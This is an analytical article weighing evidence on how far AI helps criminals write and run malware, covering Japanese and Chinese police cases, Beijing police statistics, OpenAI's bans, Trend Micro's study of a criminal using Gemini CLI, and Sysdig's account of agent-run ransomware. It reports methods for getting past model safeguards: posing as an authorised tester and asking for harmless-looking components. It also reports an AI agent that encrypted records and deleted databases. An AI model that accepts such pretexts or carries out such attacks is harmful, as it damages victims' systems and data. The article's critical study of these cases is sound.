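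Police arrested Hayashi in March 2024 for obtaining a SIM card by fraud and came across the program on a computer they had seized from his home. They knew of no damage from it. To extort anyone, he would still have had to find a vulnerable system, break in, plant the ransomware and collect the money, all of which the Hangzhou group did.

Hayashi's case is good evidence that AI can help people write malware, but poor evidence that it can help them carry out an attack. Even the help with writing malware is smaller than it looks, because people who could not write ransomware could already rent it from other criminals, though AI spared Hayashi from having to find and trust a supplier.

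A later Japanese case fits the time-saving claim. Trend Micro reports that in February 2025 Tokyo police arrested three teenagers on suspicion of using a program they had written to log in to a mobile phone company's system, obtain phone lines and resell them. They had used a chatbot to work more efficiently and make the processing faster.

The two countries' laws affect which cases become public, so these cases don't show that AI helps novices in Japan but not in China. Japan punished Hayashi for making the program. In China, making ransomware without using it would probably not have been an offence, so police would have had little reason to announce his case. The Chinese cases involve people who attacked someone or made money, and those people are more likely to have had some skill to begin with.

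### The limits of police notices

Police statements about AI in these cases rest largely on confessions. A confession can establish that a suspect used a chatbot, and investigators can check it against his devices. It is much less useful for judging how much the chatbot helped, since the suspect may not know whether he would have succeeded without it. None of the Chinese accounts suggests that anyone asked suspects this question.

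Police also choose which cases to publicise. A mention of AI attracts press attention, as it did in Hangzhou, so the published cases make AI use look more common than it is. But investigators who already have the malware and a confession have little need to read a suspect's chat history, so they may miss the use of AI in ordinary cases. Only a systematic count could show which error is larger.

There appears to be no count of AI-assisted malware cases in China. When Tokyo police arrested Hayashi, they said there had been very few cases in which police had acted over malware made with generative AI, Arab News reported.

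### The figures from Beijing's police

The nearest thing to a Chinese statistic comes from the 2025 article by Gao and colleagues in the Beijing police. They estimated that 19.98 per cent of police case categories could involve AI, or 20.98 per cent with a finer classification.

The result is less exact than its decimals suggest. Gao and colleagues do not explain how they decided that a category "could" involve AI, and they count each category once, whether it produces one case a year or ten thousand. They cite the figures as evidence that AI crime is spreading into new areas, but a single review, with data up to September 2024, cannot show change over time.

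The article's one count of real cases comes from August 2023, when the Ministry of Public Security announced that police had solved 79 cases of AI face-swapping and caught 515 suspects. Face-swapping puts one person's face on another's in a picture or video, and criminals use it to impersonate people. It doesn't involve writing malicious code. The announcement came months before the Hangzhou arrests.

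To show the growth of AI crime, the paper cites a report in which the security company Qi-Anxin says that deepfake fraud rose by 3,000 per cent in 2023 and AI-written phishing emails by 1,000 per cent. These figures don't cover malware either. The paper's list of the kinds of AI crime that police campaigns have dealt with includes rumours, telecoms fraud and pornography, but not malware.

The authors do claim that AI provides uplift by letting people without much technical background take part in crime. Chinese police would be well placed to support this claim with a case, but the authors instead cite an article about how Singapore governs AI crime. They do not mention the Hangzhou case, which had been public for a year when they revised their text in December 2024.

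Their section on cyberattacks has two pieces of evidence, both from abroad. One is a ranking by the research firm Gartner, which they present as showing that AI-enhanced attacks had become the top emerging risk for organisations worldwide. Gartner (2024) based the ranking on a survey of 274 senior risk executives, so it measures what worried them, not how often such attacks happened.

Gao and colleagues make the other, far more dramatic claim, that AI-driven ransomware hit Tokyo's smart-city network in May 2023, paralysed the subway and traffic lights, and caused severe congestion. They give no source.

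The same story appears in ItrustXforce's *The Rise of AI-Powered Ransomware Attacks in IoT*, an undated marketing post from a security vendor. The post dates the attack to 22 May 2023 and adds that the city paid a $10 million ransom, again without a source. It is unreliable on other matters too, placing the spring 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica's government in February 2023.

Japanese official records do not support the story. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's review of 2023, *内外情勢の回顧と展望*, describes a ransomware attack in July that disrupted cargo handling at the port of Nagoya for several days, and mentions website outages around the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May. It does not mention an attack on Tokyo's transport, even though it has a separate column on the misuse of generative AI. Japan had 197 ransomware cases that year, according to national figures that police in Nara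 prefecture summarised in March 2024. An attack that stopped the capital's subway would have been world news, but there seems to be no news report of one, so it almost certainly did not happen.

The article's authors include a senior officer of Beijing's cyber police. If they had known of a good Chinese example of an AI-driven attack, they would presumably have used it. The article is therefore better evidence of what worried senior officers than of what criminals were doing.

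### What the conversations show

AI companies can see what users asked for and what the model answered, which police notices leave out. When OpenAI banned the Russian-speaking malware developers in 2025, it reported that its models had refused their direct requests for malicious content. The users then asked for components that each looked harmless and probably assembled them elsewhere.

OpenAI also reported that many of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging, while others were for automating simple chores such as generating passwords or applying for jobs. The users kept returning to the same code across several conversations, which suggests steady development by people who understood the work. That fits the time-saving claim. Similar detail from the Hangzhou case would have settled what "optimise" meant there.

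OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given these users capabilities they could not have got from public sources. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the standard is lenient. Public sources contain nearly everything a programmer needs to know, but a beginner may be unable to find the right pieces and make them work together. Hayashi could have learned to write ransomware from public sources, but there is no sign that he would have. OpenAI also could not see what its users did outside ChatGPT, so it did not know whether any of the code reached a victim.

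Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* (2026) examines a crime more directly, using about 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal who worked with Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets an AI model write code and run commands on a computer. The logs cover 19 March to 21 April 2026. During that time he controlled eight computers at a dental clinic and could reach its patient database.

He typed what he wanted in plain Russian, and the AI did nearly all the technical work. When security software began to block his connection to the infected machines, he told the AI to move the operation to a new server. It set up the server, ran into errors and fixed them without his help.

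The six minutes in the title understate how long the whole job took. The new server was running after six minutes, but the infected computers had not reconnected to it. The criminal took a break, and the AI later traced the fault to the old server, which was still running. All the computers had reconnected two hours and forty minutes after his first instruction.

Trend Micro calculates that the man wrote 11 per cent of the text in the logs and the AI wrote 89 per cent. The share of text is a poor measure of contribution, since a one-line instruction can produce pages of code. The company also credits the AI with all of the coding, 90 per cent of the debugging and 80 per cent of the design, but does not explain how it measured the last two. Still, no police notice in China has given nearly as much detail about who did what.

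The logs also record failures, which police announcements rarely mention. The man's standing instructions to the AI described him as an authorised security tester, which got him past many of its safeguards. But the AI refused to write a program that would spread by itself across a network, and he moved on to something else. At other times it declined a task but suggested how he could do it by hand. An attempt to get into one company's internal systems failed because the session grew so long that the model lost track.

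It is unclear from the logs how skilled the man was, and therefore whether the AI let him do anything he could not have done himself. He already had criminal experience. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Telegram channel that he ran for five years, using AI from September 2025 to automate his content, fraud and password theft. He had also been controlling infected computers before the move. The researchers thought an experienced developer could have written the new server's code in a day. The AI would have saved such a developer that day of work, while someone who could not program would otherwise have needed an accomplice to write the code.

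### An extortion attack run by an AI agent

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack in which the AI did even more. Clark, who heads threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, calls it the first documented case of ransomware run by an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. The agent entered an exposed server through a known flaw, collected passwords and keys, and then attacked a second server that held a company's production database. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, left a ransom note and deleted whole databases.

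Sysdig inferred that an AI was at work from more than 600 pieces of code that the attacker sent. The combined evidence is strong, although Sysdig did not see the agent's instructions or conversations. The code was full of comments explaining the choice of targets, which people seldom write in throwaway code. After one failed login, the attacker worked out the cause and sent a corrected 15-line program 31 seconds later. The attacker also acted on ordinary written text on the target in a way that only made sense if it had understood the text.

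The agent handled the extortion less well. It displayed the encryption key once but did not store or send it, so, according to Clark, the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from technical documentation. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

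Clark describes the operation as driven "end-to-end" by a language model, but he told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that a person had set up the operation, provided the servers and chosen the victim. The agent also had a database administrator's password that it had not found during the attack, which suggests that someone had stolen it earlier.

Clark concludes that anyone who can pay to run an agent now has enough skill to run ransomware. He may be right that it takes less skill than before, but nobody has identified the operator, who could be a beginner or an expert saving time. Sysdig also sells protection against such attacks.

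### Why the 2023 case is a poor guide to 2026

Police in Hangzhou said ChatGPT helped with a single step, while the agent that Sysdig observed carried out most of an attack. In 2023 a chatbot mostly returned text, and the user had to run the code, work out what had gone wrong and ask again. That took some knowledge, which is one reason to expect the early cases to involve people who already had it. Tools in 2026 can run and correct the code themselves. With them, a novice like Hayashi, who had to piece together answers from several chatbots, would have had much less to do.

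The Trend Micro and Sysdig reports describe what AI agents did in unusual cases, and neither company ran a controlled test to measure how much an agent helps a beginner. In late 2025, Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* reported Google's findings that the criminal market for AI tools had matured and was making it easier for unskilled people to carry out attacks beyond their abilities. But specialists who respond to break-ins told Axios that most attackers still relied on phishing emails and stolen passwords and did not need AI to do damage.

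Criminal cases will lag behind the technology. Hayashi was convicted almost 19 months after he made his program, and news of the apparent Hangzhou judgment came about 18 months after the attack. In that time, the models available to offenders may have changed several times.
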